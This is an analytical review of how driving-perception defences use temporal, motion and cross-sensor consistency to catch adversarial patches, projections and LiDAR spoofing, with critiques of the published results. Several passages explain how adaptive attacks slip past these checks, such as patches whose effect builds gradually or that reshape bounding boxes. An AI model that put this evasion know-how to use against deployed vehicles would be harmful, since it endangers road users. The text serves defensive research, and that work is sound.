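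No threshold on the two normal curves would produce this combination. Catching 95% of attacked pairs would require a threshold of about 39.2, which only 1.4% of clean pairs would exceed. Either the scores on real video have much longer tails than normal curves, or the reference often doesn't meet the check's assumptions.

Mu's speed measurements suggest fewer false alarms than this inference does. ADAV added about 2 milliseconds per frame on clean video and about 34 on attacked video. If masking accounts for most of the extra time, ADAV masked at most about 6% of the clean frames. The true rate remains uncertain without a direct count of alarms on clean video.

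A false alarm does less harm in ADAV than in a system that brakes in response, because ADAV's masking stage often finds no region that stands out and leaves the image unchanged. The next table compares ADAV with three other defences. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas with abrupt pixel changes, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a universal defence frame surrounds the image with a border designed to counteract patches. The table gives detection quality as mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

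| Defence | Quality, attacked | Quality, clean | Frames per second, attacked | Frames per second, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.22 | 0.46 | 63 | 63 |
| LGS | 0.30 | 0.38 | 35 | 35 |
| JPEG compression | 0.23 | 0.41 | 8 | 8 |
| Universal defence frame | 0.20 | 0.43 | 62 | 63 |
| ADAV | 0.36 | 0.44 | 20 | 56 |

ADAV recovered more than half of the quality lost to the patch and reduced quality only slightly on clean video, a better balance than any of the alternatives achieved. During an attack, however, ADAV runs at 20 frames a second and the clips run at 30, so it would have to skip a third of the frames just when the detector is least reliable. Mu also designed the patches only to defeat the detector, so the results don't show how ADAV would perform against an attacker who also tried to keep the score low.

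### A reference that already contains the patch

Comparing each frame's output with the output from half a second earlier stops working half a second after a steady patch takes effect, because the earlier output then contains the same error. ADAV is designed to avoid this by keeping a queue of outputs presumed clean. If a frame passes the check, its output goes into the queue. Otherwise, ADAV masks the frame, runs the detector again and stores the new output. As long as the check catches every attacked frame and the masking works, the reference stays clean however long the patch remains in view.

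A patch that takes effect gradually can evade this arrangement. Suppose the patch's full effect adds 21.4 to the score, the difference between Mu's two means, and builds up in equal half-second steps. The score squares the difference, so dividing the change into m steps divides the amount added at each step by m². With two steps, each adds about 5.4 and the average score is 30.9. With four steps, each adds 1.3 and the average is 26.8, hardly distinguishable from ordinary driving. The average score reaches 37.7 only if about three quarters of the patch's full effect appears within half a second.

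This calculation is only an illustration, since it assumes that the patch pushes the output steadily in one direction and that its effect is unrelated to ordinary motion. But gradual growth is normal on the road. A car closing on the vehicle ahead at 5 metres a second takes eight seconds, or 16 half-second steps, to narrow the gap from 60 metres to 20. A patch whose effect begins abruptly at some distance would still cause a jump, but one whose effect strengthens with size might never cause one.

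Missed frames make the problem worse. ADAV flagged only 52% of frames with small patches and stored the outputs of the rest as clean. Half a second later, each of these outputs becomes the reference for another frame, which probably contains the same patch at nearly the same size. By the time the patch is large enough to detect easily, the reference may already include its effect.

If the patch is in view from the start, the queue has no clean output to start from. ADAV assumes that the first half second is clean, and Mu suggests cleaning it with a method such as LGS if necessary. But LGS is a weak safeguard. In tests reported in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), it restored 59.1% of detections against ordinary patches but only 19.8% against patches designed to look smooth.

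A contaminated reference could reverse the effect of the defence. If the queue contains outputs in which a patch has hidden the cars, and the patch then leaves the view, the detector finds the cars again and the score rises. The masking stage looks for the pixels that caused the change, which now belong to real cars. A similar error is possible with a clean reference when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. ADAV loses little quality on clean video, which suggests that such errors are uncommon, but an average over 100 clips could easily hide a few dangerous ones.

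### Following a patch once it has been found

Themis, a system by Han, Hu and colleagues, does not need a clean reference. It searches every tenth frame for a patch and uses the video's continuity only to reduce computation on the frames in between.

Patches tend to produce strong responses in small areas of the network's first layer, so Themis searches for these areas. It covers each one in turn and runs the detector again. If covering only one of them changes the result, Themis treats that area as the patch. It then uses optical flow to predict where the patch will be in the next nine frames and masks it there without a new search. A patch's steady movement helps it get past AdvIT but makes it easy for Themis to follow.

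The researchers tested this on videos of people walking indoors and outdoors in T-shirts printed with a patch. Without a defence, YOLOv2 found the people in 4.4% of cases. With Themis, the rate was above 93.8%, and the versions that searched only every tenth frame came within five percentage points of the version that searched every frame. Processing took 3.3 times as long as with no defence when every frame was searched, but only 15% to 25% longer when every tenth frame was searched and flow was used for the rest.

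Some versions of Themis save more time by reusing the network's internal features as well as the patch's location. They take the cleaned features from the searched frame, shift them along the flow, and run only the last part of the detector on the frames in between. This raised the speed from about 36 to 59 frames a second, but the boxes fitted the people less accurately.

Searching one frame in ten also means that a patch appearing just after a search stays unmasked for up to nine frames, or 0.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, and an unsuccessful search leaves the next nine frames unprotected. Themis relies on patches having a recognisable signature in the network rather than on disagreement between frames. When the researchers trained patches to avoid the signature, Themis still identified attacked and clean images correctly 82.1% of the time. These patches had lost most of their effectiveness,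 succeeding in only 7.9% of cases.

### Comparing LiDAR scans over time

Researchers have also applied this comparison to LiDAR, where the attacker uses laser pulses rather than a patch to make the sensor record points from an object that isn't there. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) proposes a check called 3D-TC2, which uses earlier scans to predict how objects should have moved and compares the prediction with the boxes the detector reports in the current scan. A real car's earlier positions should lead to its present one, but a newly injected car has no earlier positions.

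3D-TC2 runs at 41 scans a second, fast enough for a sensor that typically produces 10 or 20. Like ADAV, it assumes that its reference, here the earlier scans, is clean. You et al. also acknowledge that it fails when an attack hides an object consistently over time.

In *ADoPT* (2023), Cho, Cao and colleagues retested 3D-TC2 with two LiDAR detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, and compared it with their own method. The table shows the results for fake objects made of up to 200 injected points.

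| Check | False alarms | Fake cars detected | Fake cyclists detected | Fake pedestrians detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

3D-TC2 worked well for cars with either detector. For cyclists, the detection rate depended heavily on which detector supplied the boxes. Cho and colleagues attribute the errors to the boxes, which often fit small objects badly and can be wrong even without an attack. These faults affect any check that compares detections.

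ADoPT compares the LiDAR points directly. It shifts the points from ten earlier scans to where they should be now, merges them with the current scan and groups neighbouring points into clusters. It then discards every cluster that contains a point from an earlier scan and treats the remaining clusters as possible fakes.

The choice of score mattered more than the length of the history. A standard measure of the distance between two sets of points averaged 0.11 for clean scans and 0.13 for attacked ones, too close for a useful threshold. The cluster-based score averaged 4.31 for clean scans and 35.34 for attacked ones, and Cho and colleagues set the threshold at 15. Detection worked about equally well with 2 to 15 earlier scans and declined with more, so at ten scans a second the practical limit is around a second and a half of history.

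ADoPT took 2.1 seconds to process a scan on the researchers' hardware, enough time for a car at 108 km/h to travel 63 metres. A coarser version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy. The tests covered only fake objects injected into a single scan. If an attacker maintains a fake object over several scans, the check begins to find it in earlier scans too, unless the check removes the object's points from every scan before storing it.

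### Comparing movement instead of detections

More recent defences rely less on whether detections match between frames. *VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the defended car's recent motion to predict how it should move, then compares the prediction with measurements from the car's satellite positioning and motion sensors. The comparison does not include the detector's output. If a patched stop sign appears and disappears as the car approaches, the car may brake and accelerate in ways that its earlier motion would not predict. VisionGuard issues a warning at the first deviation and confirms an attack only if the deviations accumulate.

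This approach can cover hiding, misclassification and creation attacks, because all three can change how the car drives. But the evidence appears only after the car has started to respond to the error. The researchers also assume that the attacker's object is stationary, and they exclude screens and projectors, including the screen on the back of the car ahead.

VisionGuard relies on existing physical attacks having inconsistent effects as a car approaches. That was a reasonable description of the attacks its developers examined, but it is becoming less reliable. Newer patterns such as AdvSerial aim for unbroken runs of missed detections, and the better they achieve this, the less change any cross-frame check can find. A patch that keeps an object mislabelled in every frame can still create the mismatch between label and movement that PercepGuard looks for. *PhySense*, a misclassification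 defence by Yu and colleagues, also combines several kinds of evidence about an object.

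## Checking an object's label against its movement

A patch that keeps an object mislabelled in every frame rarely changes how the object moves. If the screen on the car ahead keeps that car labelled "person" for a full minute while the car behind travels at 100 km/h, the box still stays near the centre of the image, so the supposed person must be moving at about the same speed. A check that compares the label with the track can therefore raise an alarm even if the label never changes.

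Checking a label against movement works only if the true and false labels imply different movement. Cars move very differently from people, but the difference between cars and trucks is much smaller. A stop sign crosses the image exactly as a speed limit sign on the same pole would, so movement can't be used to tell them apart.

### Predicting a label from the boxes alone

PercepGuard makes the comparison with a recurrent neural network, a kind that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. Its input for each frame is four numbers: the position of the box's centre across and down the image, and the box's height and width. For each tracked object, the check runs as follows:

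1. The tracker supplies the object's box in the new frame.
2. The network updates its summary of the track.
3. A final layer turns the summary into a probability for each class, such as 78% for "car" and 5% for "person".
4. Once the track is long enough, PercepGuard compares the most probable class with the detector's label and raises an alarm if they differ.

Man and colleagues trained the network on BDD100K, a collection of dashcam videos from the United States, using five classes (bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks). The method relies on regularities in these videos, such as cars clustering near the centre of the image and pedestrians towards the sides. A pedestrian who first appears far ahead, near the centre, drifts to the edge as the camera approaches, while a car in the same lane tends to stay in the middle.

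The network chose the right class 95% of the time on unattacked video, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%. That rate is per tracked object, so a drive past 200 road users would produce about ten false alarms. Accuracy levelled off after four or five frames. Man and colleagues equate five frames with 0.17 seconds, assuming 30 frames a second. But the BDD100K tracking videos run at five frames a second, so the five frames in their test covered most of a second.

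Movement also distinguishes cases that look the same in a single frame. An object labelled "person" in the middle of the image could be a pedestrian crossing in front of a stopped car or a mislabelled car ahead. Checking whether the contents of one frame belong together can't separate these two cases.

### An attacker who also reshapes the boxes

Man and colleagues then used digital patches to make cars pass as people in 416-by-416-pixel images. One kind of attacker knew nothing of PercepGuard, while the other had its full details and optimised the patch to change the boxes as well as the label.

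| Attacker | Patch width | Cars mislabelled | Detection rate | Mislabelled and undetected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaware | 20 pixels | 83.5% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Unaware | 60 pixels | 92.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 20 pixels | 73.3% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| Adaptive | 40 pixels | 80.5% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| Adaptive | 60 pixels | 87.6% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

The last column is the share of cars mislabelled multiplied by the share of those that PercepGuard missed. The adaptive attacker changed labels less often because it was also trying to evade PercepGuard. But a bigger patch let it reshape the boxes more, and at 60 pixels about one attempt in eight fooled both the detector and the check. A patch that size would cover the whole back of most cars in the dataset.

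The adaptive attacks exploited the fact that a car's box and a pedestrian's box can move in the same way. When one car follows another at a steady 30 miles an hour, the box of the car ahead hardly moves, and neither does the box of a pedestrian standing in front of a stationary car. The attacker therefore only has to make the car's box tall and narrow, like a pedestrian's, and doesn't have to move it.

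Even so, the boxes have to change a great deal. In a separate test, the researchers altered the boxes directly, without a patch, to find the smallest change that would alter the network's predicted class. In over 87% of 181 sequences, the altered boxes had an IoU of 0.5 or less with the originals, too little overlap by a common standard to count as detections of the same object.

An attacker who is not confined to the car can make such changes more easily. Man and colleagues simulated a projector powerful enough to alter everything in the scene except the sky, with the altered area covering over half the pixels in the image. PercepGuard's detection rate fell to 42%. The paper reports an overall success rate of 62.7% for this attack, but its formula gives 88.1% × 57.7%, or 50.8%. No real projector could do this to a whole street in daylight, but the result shows how much the check depends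 on the patch being small.

### Adding the car's own speed

In addition to the four box numbers, the second version of PercepGuard uses the velocity of the car carrying the camera and the object's velocity relative to that car. Each velocity has three components, so the network takes ten numbers per frame. If the car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, for example, the network can use that speed to rule out the stationary pedestrian.

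Man and colleagues tested this version on video from Carla, a driving simulator, because it supplies the speeds along with the images. All the attacks were adaptive and used the largest patch. In some tests the attacker could also falsify readings from the speed sensor, the LiDAR (which supplies the relative velocity) or both.

| What the attacker controls | Detection rate | Mislabelled and undetected |
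| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Camera, speed sensor and LiDAR | 72.7% | 24.8% |

The 99% isn't directly comparable with the 86% for boxes alone, though the researchers present it as an improvement. The 86% comes from real video with five classes, and the 99% from simulated video with three (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs). Without an adaptive test of the boxes-only version on Carla, it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the speed data. The table is better evidence that the car's own speed matters, since falsifying it lowers the result by 14 percentage points within the same dataset. Falsifying the relative velocity lowers the result much less, probably because the network can estimate that velocity from how fast the box grows or shrinks.

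An attacker who controls all three sources does better against this version than a camera-only attacker does against boxes alone, although the datasets differ here too. Man and colleagues attribute this to the larger network being easier to fool. They also argue that nobody is likely to manage the combined attack, because its three parts must be precisely synchronised and the speed-sensor attack needs equipment within a few centimetres of the vehicle. Their argument seems fair if the attacker is a stranger in the car ahead.

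Speed data did nothing for false alarms. The rate on Carla was about 8% with or without it.

### Screens and projectors on real roads

For the road tests, the researchers mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck and put a small projector on the dashboard of the vehicle behind. They drove in a campus car park by day and night, and on a campus street only at night, because sunlight washed out the images from both devices. They showed ordinary pictures of people or stop signs in some runs, and optimised patches meant to change the label "truck" to "person" in others. They counted an attack as effective if the wrong label lasted three frames in a row.

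Using the speed data, PercepGuard flagged 43 of 45 attacks (96%). Both misses involved pictures of people shown while the two vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The patches changed the label in 20% to 52% of cases, depending on the device and the attacker, and the check caught every one of these changes, including those from adaptive attacks.

The perfect score against patches is less impressive given the test conditions. At five metres, the screen took up about as much of the image as the 20-pixel patch, which even the boxes-only version had caught 98.7% of the time. The screen would have to be at least 120 inches to match the 60-pixel patch. Man and colleagues think the physical attacks were easier to catch partly because the boxes jumped about more than in simulation, so an attack with a steadier effect would probably be harder to detect. The routes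 had speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, so motorway driving was tested only in the simulator.

The network used on the road was trained only on data from the Carla simulator. On the BDD100K videos, a Carla-trained network raised false alarms on 17% of unattacked objects. That version may not have had the speed data, but the result suggests that training only on simulator data is not enough for real traffic.

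### Objects without a track

PercepGuard can also catch some creation attacks. If a detector labels a picture of a stop sign on the back of a truck as a stop sign, the label won't match the object's movement down the road. Man and colleagues say their method does not apply to hidden objects, since hiding attacks leave no boxes to classify.

Han and colleagues, who built VisionGuard, confirmed this in simulation. They adapted PercepGuard to traffic signs and tested it on two attacks. It detected none of the runs in which a projected pattern called SLAP hid a stop sign, but all of the runs with an attack called ShapeShifter, in which the false label was a speed limit sign. The second result is odd because both signs would move identically. The attack may have disturbed the boxes, or the adapted network may have raised alarms readily. We can't tell which, because the table reports detection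 and speed but no false alarm rate.

### PhySense and evidence beyond movement

If boxes are the only evidence, an attacker who can reshape boxes can defeat the check. PhySense, the defence by Yu and colleagues, adds other properties that a patch should find hard to change. It first converts each detection into a three-dimensional box, estimated from the camera image. It then collects four kinds of evidence about the object:

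- Size: how common the object's length, width and height are for each class in existing driving data.
- Texture: the fine surface pattern in eight small regions chosen at random inside the box, which helps to tell metal from clothing.
- Behaviour: the way the object moves over time, such as turning left or changing lanes. The researchers labelled 13,857 examples to train a network for this.
- Interactions: how the object and its neighbours respond to each other. A car following a mislabelled vehicle still matches its speed and keeps its distance.

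Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label from the object's size. Suppose 400 of the 800 cars in the reference data have boxes between 1.7 and 1.9 metres wide, but only two of the 200 pedestrians do. An object of that width is then a car with probability 400/402, or 99.5%, whatever the patch on it looks like.

A conditional random field combines the evidence. This is a model that scores a complete set of labels for the scene, instead of judging each object separately. In simplified form:

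score = Σ over objects (size + texture + weighted behaviour) + Σ over interacting pairs (weight for that pair of labels)

The first three terms measure how well an object's evidence fits the label being considered, and the last measures how well two labels go together. The system learned the weights from data, so it can rely on behaviour more for one class than for another. PhySense chooses the set of labels with the highest total and treats any difference from the detector's labels as an attack. Its own labels can also serve as suggested corrections. If an object's labels have agreed in earlier frames, PhySense saves time by keeping the label instead of recalculating it.

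Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two real driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, and on simulated video from Carla. The table gives the results for large patches, and small patches made little difference.

| Data | Detection rate | Labels corrected | False alarm rate | Seconds per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes | 99.7% | 98.3% | 5.1% | 0.041 |
| KITTI | 100% | 99.99% | 0% | 0.028 |
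| Carla | 99.9% | 98.9% | 5.1% | 0.037 |

PhySense took 0.037 seconds to run on average, slightly longer than the gap between frames at 30 frames a second. It splits its work into stages that run in parallel, and in a simulator the added delay shifted the car's path by less than three centimetres on average. Most of the remaining errors were mix-ups between cars and trucks, which would seldom affect whether a car should brake.

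The paper also lists a false negative rate of 5.4% for nuScenes, defined as the share of objects that both the detector and PhySense labelled wrongly. This is inconsistent with the 98.3% of labels corrected, which should leave no more than 1.7% wrong.

The choice of test cases also makes the results look somewhat better than they should. The researchers kept only objects that the detector had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly during it. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a patch, but it leaves out the errors the detector makes without one. On a real road, those errors would set off alarms on top of the 5%.

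To see which evidence mattered, Yu and colleagues removed one kind at a time and retrained the system. The share of labels corrected fell from 98.3% to:

- 70.2% without size
- 83.3% without behaviour
- 87.0% without texture
- 88.6% without interactions

Movement helps PhySense, but size helps more. This matters because PhySense estimates size from the same camera image that contains the patch. A version that took its three-dimensional boxes from LiDAR avoided this dependence on the camera image, but was only 85.6% accurate because the LiDAR detector sometimes missed objects.

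The researchers tried three adaptive strategies. The first targeted the texture and behaviour analysis, and 12.0% of the resulting patterns got past PhySense on at least one sequence. The second used the final outputs of the detector and PhySense as feedback, and 7.0% got through. The third was meant to plant a false label in early frames that PhySense would carry forward, but it never worked. All three relied on trial and error because parts of PhySense provide no gradient to show which small change to the patch would help. The second strategy also required running every candidate patch through the full system on all the training data, which severely limited how many the researchers could test. Yu and colleagues accept that this strategy could do better with more time.

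None of the attack strategies specifically targeted the size estimate, even though losing that evidence weakens the defense most. Until someone tests such an attack, the 12% figure is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve.

The road tests used recordings from a Tesla Model 3's cameras, part of 8.6 hours of driving in car parks and on residential streets and main roads. The researchers attached printed patches to two target vehicles and used screens and a projector in darker settings. Correction was about as accurate as on the datasets, but slightly less accurate when passing traffic blocked the view.

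### Why PercepGuard did worse on other data

Yu and colleagues also ran PercepGuard on their test cases. It detected 95.9% of the attacks, close to its developers' figures, but its false alarm rate was 23.3% instead of 5%. It predicted the true class of only 72.7% of the attacked objects. It was right about every vehicle but often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles.

The paper gives two reasons. First, patches distort the boxes as well as changing the label, and the network had learned in training to associate distorted boxes with vehicles. It then sometimes classified unattacked people as vehicles too, which explains the false alarms. Second, a patch that works only intermittently can leave gaps in an attacked object's track, so that a cyclist seems to jump from place to place and the network infers the speed of a car.

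The first problem may be partly due to how the network was trained for this comparison. Man and colleagues had used hand-drawn boxes on unattacked video, which would not have taught it that association. But their own tests could hardly have exposed a bias towards "vehicle", because the true object in every patch attack they ran was a car or a truck, so a network with that bias would have detected the attacks well. The bias would cause false alarms about real pedestrians whom the detector has labelled correctly, and those are the most dangerous false alarms for a car to act on.

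### Appearance and movement in one network

A network can also learn to use the jitter that misled PercepGuard. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), published in January, describes a module that takes the detector's internal image features along with the boxes and tracks. It processes slow changes in movement separately from fast jitter, and uses both to adjust the image features before it makes a decision. For each frame it produces two sets of class probabilities, P from appearance and Q from movement. The consistency score measures how far apart they are:

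E = Σ over classes (P − Q) × ln(P / Q)

This is the symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If appearance gives "person" a probability of 90% and movement gives it 80%, with "car" taking the rest, E is about 0.08. If movement gives "person" only 10%, E is about 3.5. The developers set the threshold at 0.2 to keep false alarms below 5%. When E exceeds the threshold, the module replaces the label from appearance with the one from movement.

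Hard braking by an unattacked vehicle briefly raised the score to or just above the threshold, while a working patch kept it far above the threshold for as long as the effect lasted. Removing the information about jitter led to more missed attacks, and removing the information about slow movement led to more false alarms.

On nuScenes, the module corrected 92.1% of mislabelled objects and took 19 milliseconds, while an earlier method corrected 86.5% and took 42 milliseconds. It was trained once, with one detector on BDD100K, but still corrected over 71% of labels when attached to other detectors and tested on other datasets and attacks.

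PhySense performed worse in these tests than in its developers' own. With small projected patterns on nuScenes, it corrected 72.8% of labels, while the new module corrected 83.5%. Yu and colleagues had reported about 98% for small patches and found little difference between kinds of attack. The two studies used different detectors and patch sizes, so neither result refutes the other. But PercepGuard also performed worse when its successor's developers tested it, so none of these figures is a safe estimate of the rate to expect on a new car.

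The module's developers also tested attackers who knew its design and internal settings but could not control the tracker. Smoothing the object's apparent path lowered the correction rate to 78.6%, suppressing the jitter lowered it to 72.5%, and optimising the patch against the detector and the score together lowered it to 72.4%. In the example they plot, the score hovered around the threshold under an adaptive attack and did not return to normal.

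The paper overstates its case in claiming that physical attacks "inevitably" make an object's appearance and movement disagree. The two do disagree when a car is labelled as a person, but a car labelled as a truck can still move exactly as a truck would.

### Checking the track itself

All these methods assume that the track describes a real object's movement. Tracker hijacking, in which a few false boxes drag a track away from its object, breaks that assumption. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks the track against the object's parts. It reconstructs the parts of each object in the scene using pose estimation, which is best known for finding points such as elbows and knees in a picture of a person. It then pairs the reconstructed objects with the boxes from the detector and tracker, matching each at most once. If an attack has moved a pedestrian's box two metres to the left,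 the limbs are still where the pedestrian is, and the pairing fails.

The check is useful only if an attack on the tracker doesn't also mislead the pose estimation, so Muller and colleagues designed the reconstruction to keep this from happening automatically. They also added a recurrent network that tests whether the parts move consistently over time, to catch attacks that target both. In digital and physical tests, VOGUES detected 96.78% of attacks on average, with a false alarm rate of 3.29%.

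Adaptive attackers needed changes to the image 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. Stronger changes are easier for a person looking at the scene to notice, but that is less reassuring for a car with nobody watching, since patches don't have to be faint.

A robot-state check from 2025 replaces body parts with ordinary points in the image. Xu, Deng and Zhang, in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, borrow a technique that robots use to work out their own motion by following corners and edges from frame to frame. For each detected object, the check:

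1. finds distinctive points inside the object's box;
2. estimates their positions in three dimensions from two successive frames;
3. predicts where they should appear next, given how the perception system believes the object is moving relative to the robot;
4. measures the average distance between the predicted and observed points.

A large distance means the assumed motion doesn't match the image. The method uses no neural network, and to fool it an attacker would have to shift most of the points, which are scattered across the object. A similar comparison over the whole image checks for falsified motion-sensor readings and satellite positions.

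Xu and colleagues report detecting up to 99.5% of attacks, within 100 milliseconds. Their simulated attacks on object detection changed the detector's output directly, for instance by moving a box to an absurd position or relabelling an object as a bird. Most patches cause subtler errors. The score measures movement rather than identity, so it seems better suited to catching misplaced boxes than wrong labels on correctly placed ones.

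### Watching the defended car's own motion

VisionGuard looks for the uneven driving that a flickering detection produces, so it doesn't need the object to appear in the detector's list. It combines data from satellite positioning and the motion sensors to get a clean estimate of the car's position, heading and speed. A statistical forecasting model then makes two predictions of these values, one step ahead from a longer history and several steps ahead from only the latest few measurements. If the actual motion differs from both predictions by more than their thresholds, VisionGuard issues a warning and starts adding up the differences. It declares an attack if the total passes a third threshold within a set period, and otherwise cancels the warning.

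The second stage exists because ordinary driving often involves sudden changes. In one run without an attack, the car triggered a warning when it began to brake for a real stop sign. It then slowed smoothly, the differences stopped accumulating, and the warning ended. With a patched sign, the speed kept fluctuating until the accumulated differences crossed the threshold, about three seconds after the first warning.

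Han and colleagues report a 100% detection rate in simulation for hiding, misclassification and creation attacks, under varied light, weather, speeds and roads. They repeated the test on a closed campus road with a small unmanned vehicle that approached printed stop signs from ten metres away at 18 km/h. Their system detected the attack in all 30 runs. With unaltered signs, the false alarm rate was 3.3% when the sign was on the right and zero when it was on the left. These samples are small, and a system with a true false alarm rate of 10% would still produce no false alarms in 30 runs about 4% of the time. A short approach to one sign is also much simpler than a drive across town.

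The settings also depend on speed. In one simulated test at 45 km/h, adding up the differences over 100 time steps gave no errors in 20 attacked and 20 unattacked runs. Extending the period to 120 steps produced two false alarms, and at 90 km/h the best period was 50 steps. Heavy rain, dense fog and very bumpy roads also caused false alarms, because they made the detector's output flicker much as a patch does, and VisionGuard responds to the resulting erratic driving without identifying its cause.

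The method assumes that the positioning and motion sensors' readings have not been falsified. Han and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can falsify satellite signals, and leave that problem to other defences. PercepGuard instead relies on the speed sensor, and still needs the camera to find the object. Han and colleagues' method takes 3.1 milliseconds per frame, compared with 32 for PercepGuard in the same tests.

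The more serious limitation is that the method has nothing to measure until the car reacts. If a patch hid a stop sign during the whole approach, the car would have no reason to brake and would drive past at a constant speed, just as the forecasting model predicted. The researchers argue that no stationary patch can work in every frame, and offer a proof that the chance of one doing so shrinks exponentially with the number of frames. But the proof multiplies the chances for individual frames together as if they were independent, and neighbouring frames are not.

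## Checking one sensor against another

Label-and-movement checks have nothing to examine when a patch hides the car ahead in every frame. But the car's body still reflects laser pulses and radio waves, so a cross-modal check compares the camera's list of objects with a separate list from another sensor.

### Matching two lists of objects

For a camera and a LiDAR, the comparison runs as follows:

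1. Run a separate detector on each sensor's data to get two lists of objects. A fusion network that takes both inputs at once gives only one list, which leaves nothing to compare.
2. Pair each image with the LiDAR scan closest to it in time. Then use each object's estimated velocity to shift its LiDAR box to where the object was when the camera took the image.
3. Convert both lists to the same coordinates, usually by projecting the LiDAR boxes onto the image.
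4. Match boxes across the two lists, using each box at most once.
5. Set aside any object that one sensor had little chance of detecting because the object was out of its view, behind something or too far away.
6. Score the objects that remain unmatched on either list.

The projection requires the camera's focal length f, in pixels, and its position relative to the LiDAR. A point X metres to the right of the camera and Z metres ahead appears f × X/Z pixels to the right of the image's centre. If f is 1,000, a car 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead appears 100 pixels right of centre.

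The steps are the same for a radar, but the matches are looser because its sparse returns give only a rough direction and show little of an object's shape. Radar also picks up railings and drain covers, but its speed measurements separate moving vehicles from this stationary clutter.

### Clock errors and the matching tolerance

Two sensors seldom record at exactly the same moment. If a LiDAR makes ten scans a second, an image can be up to 50 milliseconds away from the nearest scan. Common driving software pairs the messages with the closest timestamps and rejects a pair if the gap exceeds a tolerance, according to *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025). The tolerance was 100 milliseconds in the paper's test network.

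The check can correct for a gap that the timestamps reveal. It can't correct for an error in the clocks themselves. Suppose a car is approaching at 20 metres a second relative to the sensors, and the LiDAR's clock is wrong by 50 milliseconds. The error shifts the car by

20 × 0.05 = 1 metre

The distance tolerance for matching detections has to exceed the relative speed multiplied by the largest likely clock error, plus the errors the two detectors make in placing their boxes. If the tolerance is smaller, the check can report one real car as two unmatched objects. For two cars driving towards each other at 20 metres a second each, a clock error of 50 milliseconds alone accounts for 2 metres.

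A wide matching tolerance makes hidden objects easier to miss. If a patch hides a pedestrian standing half a metre from a parked car, the pedestrian's LiDAR box may match the car's camera box. Matching each box only once helps, because the car's own LiDAR box is then left unmatched. Comparing sizes and labels also helps.

The direction of the shift also matters. In the example above, moving the car 1 metre closer shifts it only from 100 to 105 pixels right of centre, while moving it 1 metre sideways shifts it by 50 pixels. Matching on the image therefore tolerates errors in distance. This suits a camera that measures distance poorly, but the check would not detect a wrong distance from the camera system.

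### Finding an object the camera has missed

PercepGuard and PhySense start from the camera's list of objects, but a cross-modal check can start from the LiDAR's. If a car pulls out of a side road with a patch already hiding it from the camera, the LiDAR still records a solid object about 1.8 metres wide in the lane, and the check finds no matching camera box. This works even if the camera has never detected the car.

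Checking a camera detection against LiDAR requires enough LiDAR points on the object. If a LiDAR's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, about 280 of them hit the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high at 20 metres. The number falls with the square of the distance, so only about 11 hit it at 100 metres. A camera may easily identify a car at that range when the LiDAR detector can't, so a check that required a match would raise constant false alarms.

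Occlusion causes a similar problem. A LiDAR on the roof can detect a car over a hedge that blocks the view of a camera behind the windscreen. The check can use the LiDAR's distances to work out whether something stands between the camera and the object, although there is no clear yes or no when the object is only partly covered.

One way to handle both problems is to weight each missing detection by how surprising it is. Let pᵢ be the probability that the camera's detector finds an object like object i, with that size, distance and visibility, when there is no attack. The score for hidden objects is then

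S = −Σ ln(1 − pᵢ), summed over LiDAR objects with no camera match

A nearby car in plain view might have p = 0.98, which adds 3.9 to the score if the camera misses it. A distant, half-covered car with p = 0.30 adds 0.36. One missed nearby car therefore adds more to the score than ten missed distant ones. The same formula works for creation attacks, with pᵢ as the chance that the LiDAR detects an object the camera has reported. Adding up scores over many frames would overstate the evidence, because misses in neighbouring frames are not independent.

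### Which sensor is wrong, and why

When an object appears in only one sensor's data, either sensor could be wrong. Attackers can target the LiDAR as well as the camera, and Shahriar and colleagues note that laser signals can add objects to a LiDAR's data or erase them. Most patterns of disagreement can also occur without an attack.

| Disagreement | Possible attack | Possible ordinary cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
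| Only the LiDAR reports a car | Patch hides the car, or lasers add false points | Darkness, glare or a dirty lens; spray that reflects the laser |
| Only the camera reports a person | Patch or projection creates a person, or lasers erase LiDAR points | Poster or reflection; person beyond the LiDAR detector's range |
| The sensors give different labels | Patch changes the camera's label | Unusual object, or too few LiDAR points |
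| Many objects are out of place | False timestamps | Clock drift, or a camera knocked out of position |

The pattern of disagreement between sensors across the whole scene can narrow down the cause. A patch usually affects one object or a few, while fog weakens detection at long range in every direction. A clock error displaces objects in proportion to their speed relative to the car, so it doesn't displace those keeping pace with it. A camera knocked sideways displaces everything. These patterns don't distinguish a deliberate clock error from an accidental one.

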